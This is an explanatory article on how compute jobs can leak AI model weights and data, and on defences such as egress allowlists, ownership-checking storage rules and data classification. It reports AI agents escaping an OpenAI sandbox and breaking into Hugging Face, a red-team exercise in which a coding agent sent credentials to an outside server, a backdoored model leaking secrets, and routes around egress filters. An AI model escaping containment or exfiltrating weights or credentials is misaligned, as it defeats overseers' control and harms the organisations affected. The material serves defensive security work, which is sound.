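# Model theft and data exfiltration through compute jobs: network egress restrictions and data classification

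## What a compute job is and why weights and data are at risk

A compute job is a program that someone submits to run on machines they do not manage, together with its inputs, permissions and outputs. A shared compute platform is a cluster or cloud service that runs such jobs for many users or teams on common hardware, storage and networks. Companies and laboratories use these platforms to train, adapt and test AI models and to serve them to customers. One person's code therefore runs on the same systems that hold other teams' data and often model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who can submit a job may be able to make it read those assets and exfiltrate them, which means moving them out of the environment without authorisation.

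Two controls aim to prevent the theft of weights and data through compute jobs. Network egress restrictions limit where a job may send traffic and how much. Data classification labels data by sensitivity, and the platform runs a job only in an environment approved for the data the job reads.

### One job from submission to result

An engineer might want to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model a little further) on a file of past customer conversations. The engineer writes a short training script on a laptop and submits it to the company's cluster. Kinetic is a tool that runs Python code on Google Cloud's AI chips, and its guide, *Run ML workloads on cloud TPUs and GPUs*, divides the process after submission into five steps: package, build, schedule, run and collect. Other platforms differ in the details but typically follow the same outline.

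The tool checks that the engineer has valid credentials for the cloud account and the cluster, a step that Kinetic's *Architecture Overview* places before any upload. It bundles the script with the rest of the project folder and uploads the training data to cloud storage. It then builds a container image, which packages the software the script needs, including third-party libraries. Most of those libraries come from public repositories, so this step brings code written by strangers into the job.

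The scheduler in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on clusters, then finds a machine for the job and can start a new one if none is free. That machine fetches the container image, mounts the storage so that remote files appear as ordinary folders, loads the weights of the base model and starts training. Log messages stream back to the laptop. When training ends, the machine uploads the result to cloud storage, and the tool downloads it and deletes the job. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a training script saves along the way, can remain in storage, and Kinetic lets the engineer read them from a laptop. A legitimate fine-tuning job can therefore leave a set of weights accessible from a machine outside the cluster.

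The job does all this under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program and determines which storage and services the program can use. If the engineer names no account, Kubernetes assigns a default one and, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, automatically passes its credentials to the job. The default account can do very little inside Kubernetes, but default accounts on cloud services may have broader access. The default identity of Google Cloud's AI platform can access Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and Google gives this as one reason to attach a separate account to each training job, which it lets customers do. With a broad default, a job that needs one file of conversations may be able to read much more. Narrow accounts take effort to maintain, and Google allows only 20 custom ones per project and region for each service, so a large team will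 probably share them.

Egress is network traffic leaving an environment. A fine-tuning job needs some egress to fetch data and store results, but it rarely needs access to the whole internet. It usually has that access unless someone restricts it. Kubernetes, for example, allows all outbound connections by default, according to its *Network Policies* documentation.

The tool does not inspect what the script does, either. Kinetic's *Security and Threat Model* describes arbitrary code execution as the product's purpose and treats every user who can submit jobs as trusted. It leaves protection against those users to the infrastructure, through network policies, minimal permissions and separation between teams. This is reasonable, because researchers could do little with a platform that rejected unfamiliar code, but it means that security depends mostly on the controls around the job.

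### Why a copy of the weights is worth stealing

Weights cost far more to produce than to use, and a thief pays only to use them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Production costs have since grown, and ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying Financial Times reporting, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a rival state with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage.

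Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's control. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this to someone running a private copy, and the model's safety training offers limited protection, as open-weight models show. Developers publish the weights of these models for anyone to download. In guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warned that organisations holding such weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A stolen model's safeguards are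 just as weak, and its developer never judged the model safe to release.

It is uncertain whether anyone has stolen the weights of a leading model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. However, the public record is a poor guide to what states have done, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

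### Two terabytes against one gigabyte

The size of a model depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one takes up. For one trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

Real models fall in this range. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese open-weight model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. In the 4-bit format that Moonshot released, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

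Most of a company's other secrets are far smaller than its model weights. A table of one million customers, with a kilobyte of text on each, takes up 1 gigabyte, or 1/2,000 the size of the trillion-parameter model. A 500-megabyte source-code repository is 1/4,000 the size of the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) bases its threat model on the fact that someone stealing weights has to move much more data out of the data centre than someone stealing customer records. It also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, whereas each leaked customer record harms the person it describes even if no others leak.

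Which controls suit an asset depends on its size. An egress cap, a limit on the rate or total volume of data that may leave, can hold back terabytes for a long time while letting ordinary results through. It does almost nothing to protect the customer table, which may fit inside a normal day's legitimate output. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, states that its bandwidth limits assume the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and it calls for other controls where this is not the case. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up only 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the assumption may well fail on a busy platform.

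For small secrets, the useful controls are an egress allowlist, which limits the destinations a job may contact, and data classification, which helps determine whether the job should read the data at all. Some secrets are small enough to get past both controls, and RAND pointed out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. In a later report, RAND found that algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, are much harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people.

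### Distillation is a different problem

An attacker can also copy much of what a model can do without access to the cluster. In distillation, someone sends a model many questions, often through the same interface that paying customers use, and trains a second model on the answers. When Kimi K3's weights came out, Digital Trends reported that White House officials had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model, and that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

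RAND includes distillation among its ways of attacking a model because its study covers mimicry of weights as well as theft. The two need largely different defences. Distillation uses the model's answers, which the provider sends out as its product, so neither a list of approved destinations nor a sensitivity label on the weights will stop it. Limits on how many queries one set of credentials may make, which RAND recommends, are better suited. Someone who distils a model also has to pay for a training run and gets only an imitation, while someone who exfiltrates the weights has the model itself.

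### Who might misuse a job

An outsider usually needs a login, which they may get by tricking an employee or finding an exposed password. They can then submit jobs in that employee's name. Kinetic lists compromised credentials among the threats it does not protect against, because whoever holds them can run code as the user. The scheduler would normally accept these jobs, since they are valid requests from a valid account.

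Insiders already have logins and know where the weights are and what an ordinary job looks like. RAND's experts disagreed about many things but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

In other cases, the person who submits the job is honest and the harm comes from something the job loads, such as a software library, a dataset or a model from elsewhere. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that attackers who broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used a malicious dataset to run their own code and steal cloud credentials. A downloaded model can do similar damage. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and one rented chip to hide a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered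 its trigger, it leaked the project's credentials.

The newest actor is an AI agent, a model that carries out a task by choosing and running commands. Developers train and test agents inside jobs, in sandboxes meant to keep their actions from affecting the outside world. OpenAI disabled internet access for some of these tasks but left its agents a route to an internal service that supplied software packages. In 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, left their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The categories of actor can overlap, because these agents ran inside OpenAI's jobs but were outsiders to Hugging Face,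 where they got in with a malicious dataset.

### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a platform needs depends on which attackers it must withstand. The usual scale for rating that protection comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and collected 38 ways to get at weights, from exploiting unpatched software to armed break-ins. It estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, then defined a security level (SL) for each class.

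| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the handful of operations they prioritise most |

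On a shared compute platform, RAND's security levels only start to be useful at SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders, and a stolen login or a poisoned library gives an attacker nearly the same access as an insider. Hardware-enforced limits on output rate first appear at SL4. As of 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

The levels rest on the judgement of experts RAND interviewed, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale has still become a common reference. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to move a system from SL3 towards SL4 by increasing the time a covert theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level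 3 (SL3)* (2026) translates SL3 into 262 specific controls that an organisation could put in place within six to 12 months. According to ProtoThema, security assessments in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three.

RAND's 2024 list of attacks does not include an AI agent acting on its own from inside a job. Such an agent already runs code under a service account, much as an employee's script does, so SL3 is probably the nearest fit. The fit may still be loose, because the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion carried out thousands of actions at a pace few disgruntled employees could match.

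## How a job can carry weights or data out

A compute job can exfiltrate weights or data only if it can read the asset, hold or transform it, and has a route out of the environment. In principle, removing any one of these conditions stops the theft. But legitimate jobs need all three, so ordinary platform features supply them, and most controls only narrow a condition rather than remove it.

### The three conditions

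A job can read whatever its service account can open, plus any storage that the platform mounts for it. Restricting the account to the files that one job needs reduces this access considerably. Data classification gives each input a sensitivity label, which records how much harm disclosure would do and which handling rules apply. A job can be stopped before it starts if its inputs' labels don't suit the cluster, account or network zone where it will run or send its output. Neither control helps much when the job has a good reason to read the asset. A fine-tuning job, for example, cannot run without the base model's weights.

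A job can hold and transform what it reads because it has memory, local disks and the freedom to run any code. A program that can load a set of weights can also copy, compress or encrypt it, and a scanner that looks for known files will probably not recognise the result. This ability is the hardest condition to remove, because training consists of transforming weights. A platform can remove it for people who need only a model's answers by keeping the weights in a separate service that their jobs query. Researchers who want to change the model or study its internals still need the weights, so the platform can at most require that someone review their code before it runs.

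A job that carries out weights or data usually does so through its network connection, its permission to write to storage, or the log messages it sends back to the user. Network egress restrictions address the connection. A release gate covers the other two routes by requiring stored results and logs to pass a check before they move to a less protected environment.

### Default permissions on Google's Vertex AI

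Default settings can create the first condition unintentionally. *ModeLeak*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two examples in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and serving models. The Hacker News reported the findings in November 2024. Google has since fixed both flaws.

One flaw concerned custom jobs, which run a customer's own code to train or tune a model. These jobs ran in a tenant project, a Google-owned area that hosts resources for a customer. They acted under a service agent, a service account that Google creates and manages. The researchers needed only permission to create custom jobs. They submitted one containing their own software and examined what its service agent could do. It could create storage buckets (named containers for files) in the customer's project, read, write and delete every bucket there, and access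 every table in BigQuery.

The service agent probably had such broad access because it had to work for every job without any setup. Google could not know in advance which bucket a customer's training script would need, and an agent with access to all of them never causes a job to fail for lack of permission. The drawback is that anyone allowed to run code in a job can also read everything the agent can.

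The other flaw concerned models that customers deploy to answer requests. The researchers altered a model so that it ran their code when the platform loaded it, then deployed it in a test project. In a real attack, a data scientist might download such a model from a public repository and unknowingly deploy it. The model ran under a read-only account, and the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete things failed. But through that account they could see the other models deployed in the project, download the software images that contained them, and copy the storage buckets that held their files.

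Those buckets also contained adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's web console had greyed out the export button for tuned language models, but an account that could read the files directly could still copy them. Read-only access, which administrators often treat as safe, protects a model from tampering but is enough to steal it.

Unit 42 reported that Google had eliminated these specific issues, without describing the changes. It advised customers to keep development and test environments separate from production, to let very few people deploy models in sensitive projects, and to validate every model before deploying it.

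Broad default permissions remained after the fixes. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined a Vertex AI service for Ray, a software library that spreads work over many machines. They found that a user with a role meant only for viewing could take full control of a cluster's main machine and obtain the credentials of the same service agent that custom jobs use. Those credentials let the user read and write storage and BigQuery data. Google told them that the service was "working as intended" but forwarded the report to its product team.

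Google responded differently to Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which found that the default identity of AI agents on Vertex AI could read every storage bucket in the customer's project (The Hacker News, *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private Artifacts*, 31 March 2026). Google changed the deployment process, rewrote its documentation and advised customers to supply their own service accounts. That advice is sound, but it does not cover batch inference, which runs a model over many inputs at once. Google Cloud states that batch inference still uses the default agent to access storage and BigQuery even when a customer has configured a custom account.

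### Stolen credentials at IBM's clients

An attacker with a valid login may not need a flaw in the platform. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team has carried out in exercises for clients. It covers four parts of a training environment: the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code, the cloud machines that do the training, the storage that holds the results, and the model registry, a catalogue of the best-performing versions. The registry shows a thief which model is worth taking.

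In these exercises, each system tended to contain credentials for the next. In one scenario, the attacker takes over a data scientist's workstation, logs in to a cloud notebook, finds a plain-text password for a model-tracking server, and uses it to download the models. In another, the attacker finds a token for the company's source-code system on a shared drive and alters a training project. Many companies' training environments fetch and run updated code automatically, so the attacker's code runs without the attacker submitting a job. On Amazon's SageMaker, as on Vertex AI, read-only access to the service and its storage was enough to download registered models.

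Hawkins recommends keeping passwords out of notebooks, deleting old model files, shutting down idle machines, and protecting machine-learning staff as carefully as database administrators. Hawkins also recommends restricting which network addresses can read model storage, which matters particularly for compute jobs. If only machines inside the cluster can read the storage, a stolen password is useless from outside, and the thief has to work through a job that egress restrictions can constrain.

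The study also includes search queries for detecting theft in activity logs. One flags any account that lists the available models, looks up a model's details and downloads files within 24 hours. An engineer might do the same for legitimate work, so a busy team would probably have to compare each alert with that person's usual behaviour.

### Reaching another customer's data

Hosted platforms run jobs for many companies, known as tenants, and rely on isolation to keep those jobs apart. If the isolation fails, a job may be able to read another tenant's assets. *SAPwned*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes such a failure in SAP AI Core, a service where customers of the German software company SAP train and run models.

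The researchers began as ordinary SAP AI Core customers running a legitimate training procedure. According to Security Affairs' *SAPwned flaws in SAP AI core could expose customers’ data*, they then took over the service and reached other customers' private files and the credentials for those customers' Amazon, Microsoft and SAP cloud accounts. SecurityWeek reported that they found five bugs and gained administrator control of the cluster. SAP fixed the bugs on 15 May 2024.

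Wiz argued that AI services are especially prone to this problem because running a customer's model amounts to running arbitrary code. Its own findings give the argument some support. SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments* noted that SAP AI Core was the third AI service in which Wiz found poor isolation, after Hugging Face and Replicate. Replicate runs models for its customers, and Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a request queue there that several customers probably shared. These three cases do not show how common the problem is, since Wiz went looking for it, but they do show that it is not confined to one company.

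A more recent flaw worked in the opposite direction and could send a customer's model to an attacker. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* examined the software that customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. If the customer named no storage bucket, the software chose a predictable name and checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it. An attacker with no access to the customer's project could create the bucket first, receive the model, and replace it with a harmful version that would run the attacker's code once the customer deployed it.

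Google fixed the flaw by adding a random element to the name on 31 March 2026 and a check on ownership on 15 April. The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks using the flaw. More worryingly, the study found that the account that ran deployed models, which had exposed other teams' models in 2024, could still read files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with trained weights. Both fixes that Unit 42 describes concern the upload, not what this account can read.

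Customers can do little about weak isolation because the provider controls how jobs are isolated, but they can decide which data to expose to that risk. A classification rule might allow public data on a multi-tenant service but require a dedicated cluster for unreleased weights.

### Routes out of the environment

Once a job holds an asset, the time needed to steal it depends on the capacity of the available routes. The times below are for the 2-terabyte model and the 1-gigabyte customer table compared earlier. They assume a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection, name lookups that carry 10 kilobytes per second and a portable drive that writes 200 megabytes per second, though real speeds vary widely. Default deny, the first control listed, blocks every connection not explicitly permitted.

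| Route | Typical capacity | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct internet connection | Gigabits per second; the model takes about 27 minutes and the table about 1 second | Default deny with an egress allowlist; an egress cap |
| Cloud storage owned by someone else | Similar to a direct connection | Rules that check who owns the storage as well as its address |
| Permitted internal service | From kilobytes per request up to the full speed of the network | Limits on what the service accepts and where it can connect |
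| Name lookups (DNS) | Kilobytes per second; the model takes about six years and the table about 28 hours | An internal name server that answers only for approved names; limits on the number of lookups |
| Job outputs and logs | Megabytes to gigabytes for logs; a complete copy of the model for checkpoints | A release gate; size limits |
| Less protected cluster sharing the same storage | The whole asset, with no transfer needed | Separate storage; sensitivity labels that the platform checks against the target environment |
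| Physical media | Terabytes per drive; the model takes about 3 hours to copy | Controls on entry and removable devices; encrypted disks |

Storage owned by someone else is difficult to block because large cloud providers serve many customers from the same addresses. An allowlist that lets a job save its results to the provider's storage service may also let it write to a thief's bucket. The Vertex AI upload flaw shows that this can happen even when the customer does nothing unusual.

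A job can send data out through a permitted service if that service makes its own connections. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025) includes a case from December 2024 involving VPC Service Controls, which puts a protective perimeter around a customer's cloud services. Google's Gemini models could fetch media files from web addresses that a user supplied, and an attacker inside the perimeter could misuse this feature to send data out. Google fixed this by making such requests return an error whenever a perimeter is in place. The job itself did not need to connect to the internet, so an allowlist applied only to the job would not have blocked the leak.

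DNS, the system that translates domain names into IP addresses, often stays open when an administrator blocks everything else, because many programs fail without it. Sending data out through DNS is normally far too slow for a large model but fast enough for a customer table. Covert channels, which pass information through something not meant to carry it, are often slow too.

A job can leak weights or data through shared storage even if the protected cluster has no network route out. The job saves a checkpoint as usual, and a second job on a less protected cluster reads it and sends it on. Each job may comply with its own cluster's rules, so linking the two steps requires a control that follows the data, such as a sensitivity label on the checkpoint. A remote attacker cannot use physical media without an accomplice near the machines.

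### Platforms that trust every submitter

Some platforms do not try to stop malicious jobs submitted by authorized users. Kinetic trusts everyone who can submit a job and, unusually, lists malicious insiders among the threats it does not protect against.

Kinetic's protections are meant to stop people who cannot submit jobs. It records a digital fingerprint of the code at submission and checks it before the job runs, so someone who can write to the storage bucket but cannot access the cluster cannot swap in different code. It also limits access to its buckets to the cluster's service accounts. These measures do not separate users from one another, because every job in the cluster can read the shared jobs bucket. That bucket may contain passwords or keys that another user has forwarded to a job, so Kinetic recommends forwarding only what the job needs and using short-lived tokens.

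Trusting the submitter leaves no defence at this layer, because an honest engineer, a thief with the engineer's password and an engineer whose script includes a poisoned library all present the same valid credentials. Inspecting the script would not reliably distinguish theft from legitimate work either, since a normal fine-tuning job also reads weights, transforms them and writes a copy somewhere. The difference is whether the job should have had those weights and where the copy goes. Storage permissions, data classification and network rules can enforce limits on both, even when the submitter is untrustworthy.

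### Linwei Ding at Google

Controls on compute jobs do not stop someone from copying files without running a job. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, which gave him authorised access to confidential documents about them. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of these documents to his personal Google Cloud account. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

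A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did so because the evidence did not prove that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge said that range did not fully reflect the seriousness of the theft.

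The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four other Chinese firms linked to it.

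The trade secrets in the case described chips, networking hardware and the software that coordinates them, not model weights, which are far larger. At about 3 kilobytes of plain text per page, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes, roughly 1/330,000 the size of a 2-terabyte model. Even with diagrams, uploads of this size spread over a year would use little of an egress cap designed to protect weights. An allowlist might not have stopped them either, since Google employees have good reason to connect to Google Cloud.

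Ding worked from a company laptop, which restrictions on compute jobs do not cover. He still met all three conditions: his role let him read the documents, the laptop let him hold and transform them, and his personal account gave him a route out. Google had a data loss prevention system on that route, which is software that looks for confidential material leaving a network. The 2024 indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleges that the system missed the documents because Ding had changed their format before uploading them.

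## How an egress allowlist works

An egress allowlist blocks all of a compute job's outbound connections by default, a policy called default deny, and permits only those to destinations an administrator has listed. A blocklist instead allows every connection except those to destinations known to be harmful. It gives little protection against a planned theft, because a thief can rent a new server that isn't on the list.

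Default deny is standard advice. A security control from NIST, the US standards institute, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, applies the rule to both inbound and outbound traffic. Machine-learning platforms tend to offer it as a setting that customers have to choose. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for training and serving models, can allow all outbound internet traffic or only traffic to approved destinations, according to the company's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation*. Databricks' *What is serverless egress control?* describes a similar choice on the company's data processing and machine learning platform.

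Default deny works without anyone having to judge what a job intends. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent routine-looking instructions that included sending the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside server. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* concludes that the model had nothing abnormal to detect, because the instructions came from its own user. Only limits on the environment, such as egress rules and restricted file access, would work in such a case.

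### From name lookup to request

Suppose a training job needs a file from storage.example.com. The job looks up the name, connects to an address, completes an encrypted handshake and sends a request. A filter can act at any of these steps, but it has different information available at each one.

The job first sends the destination's hostname to a name server, which returns an IP address. A filter at this step receives the hostname and can answer, refuse or log the query. It has no information about what the job will send later or whether the job will use the address.

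The job then opens a connection to that address on a numbered port, usually 443 for encrypted web traffic. A firewall can read the address, port and protocol but not the domain name, because the job looked that up in a separate exchange with a different machine. Filtering by address is hard to fool, since traffic with a false destination would never reach the thief. But many websites share an address and cloud services change theirs, so permitting one site may mean permitting a whole range of addresses. Even some filters that accept domain names have this weakness. Databricks' *Manage network policies for serverless egress control* describes a filter that admits every domain sharing an IP address with a permitted domain.

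The job and the server then perform a handshake to agree on how to encrypt their traffic. The job's first message normally includes the domain it wants in plain text, because one server may host many domains. A firewall can compare this name with the allowlist, but the job supplies the name. Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns that its firewall's domain lists check the stated name but not the address, so a job could name an approved site while connecting somewhere else. A newer option, documented in AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall*, also checks that the address came from a lookup of the approved domain. If either check fails, the firewall blocks the connection.

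Filtering by domain name leaves another gap because a job sends the name only after it has opened a connection. By then, the firewall has already let the job reach the server. AWS describes this as a narrow window that a sophisticated attacker could try to use. Its remedy, session holding, keeps traffic from reaching the destination until the firewall has verified the name.

Filtering by stated name may also become less useful. *RFC 9849*, an internet standard published in March 2026, specifies a way to encrypt the opening message. An observer can then tell which service provider the job is contacting but not which of the provider's sites. The standard suggests that companies could switch the feature off on machines they manage, or intercept and decrypt the traffic. Switching it off works only if the software respects the setting, and a job that runs arbitrary code can ignore it.

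Last, the job sends its request, which states what to fetch or upload and carries the credentials for doing so. An ordinary firewall can measure the size and timing of this traffic but cannot read it. A proxy can read it if the job's encrypted connection ends at the proxy, which then inspects the request and opens a second connection to the destination. AWS has a proxy in preview that filters by web address path and type of request, which would let an administrator allow downloads from a site but block uploads. Even a download request sends some data out, so this filtering limits exfiltration but cannot fully prevent it. The proxy also handles every job's credentials in readable form, which makes it a target for attackers.

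| Filter | What it reads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name server | The domain the job looks up | Connections straight to an address; everything after the lookup |
| Address and port | Destination address, port and protocol | Which site or account behind a shared address the job is using |
| Domain name in the handshake | The name the job states | False names, unless the firewall also checks the address; encrypted names; the account |
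| Decrypting proxy | The whole request, including credentials | Data disguised as a normal request; traffic it cannot decrypt |

### Where the rule runs

An egress rule can't reliably restrict a job that can change the rule. An administrator can place the rule inside the job's container, on the host machine that runs the container, or at a gateway that connects the whole cluster to outside networks.

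The rule might be a setting inside the container that directs traffic to a proxy. Ordinary software will follow the setting, so it is useful for catching mistakes. But a malicious job can ignore it, and a job with administrator rights in the container can probably delete it. Anthropic took this into account in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside that operating system and would keep working even if an agent took full control of it. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal.

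A job cannot alter a rule enforced on its host unless it escapes its container. Google Cloud's *Cloud NGFW Enterprise Domain/SNI Filtering Codelab* describes a firewall that applies rules at each workload's host. Such a firewall can give each job its own allowlist. It can also block traffic between two jobs on the same cluster, which might never pass through a gateway.

A gateway offers even more separation, because a job that has taken over its host has not taken over the gateway. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* recommends routing all internet-bound traffic from many private networks through one central firewall. However, the gateway can filter only the traffic that reaches it, and name lookups through AWS's own name servers take a different path. An administrator could also easily overlook that, by default, AWS's domain lists inspect only traffic that originates in the firewall's own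 network. Unless the other networks' address ranges are added, even a correct allowlist will not apply to most jobs.

A job can also change the rules through the cloud provider's management tools if its service account has permission. Databricks lets only account administrators change network policies. AWS suggests organisation-wide policies that stop users from creating networks without a name-lookup filter, because a user could otherwise avoid the filter by creating a new network.

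Who can grant exceptions to an allowlist matters as much as where it is enforced. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions on each command, and a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user can cause it to exempt a command. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission requests. The original version of Cowork had no component that could grant exceptions. That design is better for a shared compute platform, because the person requesting an exception may be trying to steal the model or data.

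### A short allowlist for a training job

The allowlist below would suit a job that fine-tunes a language model. It uses a private endpoint, which connects the organisation's network to a cloud service without crossing the public internet. Anything not in the table stays blocked.

| Permitted destination | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Internal name server | Look up the destinations in this table | Refuses all other names |
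| Package mirror | Install software libraries | Downloads only |
| Cloud storage, through a private endpoint | Read the base model and training data; save checkpoints | Only buckets that the organisation owns |
| Internal tracking server | Report training progress | Accepts only short numerical records |

When the job installs a library, the name server returns the address of the package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores public software packages. The firewall permits that address and the stated name matches the allowlist, so the job downloads the file without contacting the public internet.

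When the job saves a checkpoint to the organisation's own storage, the name server returns the address of the private endpoint. The endpoint confirms that the organisation owns the bucket, then accepts the upload. The allowlist does not control who reads the checkpoint afterwards, so stored output needs a separate check.

If a poisoned library in the job tries to contact a website that isn't on the allowlist, the name server refuses the lookup. The library might skip the lookup if it already contains the site's numerical address, but the firewall drops the connection because no rule permits that address. Either layer alone would normally be enough to stop the connection.

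A job that tries to save the checkpoint to a thief's bucket at the same cloud provider is hard to block. The provider's storage domain is on the list, so the lookup succeeds. The address belongs to the provider and the name in the handshake is genuine, so the firewall allows the connection. Only the encrypted request identifies the bucket and its account. Without the ownership condition in the table, the allowlist would let the job send the model out at full network speed.

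Listing individual buckets helps where the provider gives each one its own domain name. Databricks warns that adding only a storage service's base domain could allow access to every storage resource in the region. But the Databricks filter also allows domains that share an IP address with a listed domain, so even a precise entry may allow access to another bucket.

Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention* describes the same problem on Azure and sorts destinations by whether an attacker could write to them. Microsoft's identity service and container image registry are low risk because an attacker can't write to them, but storage and one of its content-delivery services are riskier. For the content-delivery service, Microsoft advises replacing a rule that covers the whole service with two exact domain names.

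A good test for any entry on an allowlist is whether the site lets anyone open an account and upload files. A code-hosting site such as GitHub does, so it fails the test, however reputable it is.

### Rules that check who owns the storage

A rule that checks a bucket's owner instead of its domain can block an outsider's bucket. All four platforms discussed here support this, with different gaps.

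AWS lets customers attach a policy to the private endpoint through which jobs reach storage. The sample policy in its guide denies every operation on Amazon S3, its main storage service, unless the bucket belongs to the customer's organisation. This rule applies whatever credentials the job uses, so a thief who puts the key to their own account inside a job still can't upload data to their own bucket through the endpoint. The policy covers only traffic that passes through the endpoint, so the firewall also has to block the ordinary internet route to S3.

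On Google Cloud, a VPC Service Controls perimeter allows a copy between two buckets if both are inside it and blocks the copy if one is outside. It also blocks anyone using stolen credentials to read a protected bucket from an unauthorised network. But Google Cloud states that the perimeter does not block third-party services on the internet, and *Set up a VPC Service Controls perimeter* tells customers to add network rules that do. Some Google services do not support perimeters, and perimeters do not fully control metadata, such as bucket names. Metadata is far too small to carry model weights, but it might carry a password.

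Azure's version is a service endpoint policy, which limits a network to storage accounts that the administrator names. The policy also needs an entry for accounts that Microsoft runs, because Azure Machine Learning uses them to set up its machines. Azure's approved-destinations mode instead creates private endpoints to the workspace's own storage, key store and image registry. Each endpoint leads to one resource, so the job does not need access to Azure storage in general.

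In Databricks' restricted mode, user code has to reach cloud storage through Unity Catalog, the platform's system for data permissions, or a similar managed connection. Databricks' *Data exfiltration protection architecture* recommends that only administrators register new storage locations in Unity Catalog, since a user who could add one could point a job at an outsider's bucket. An administrator can restore direct access by adding the storage domain to the allowlist, but this brings back the original problem.

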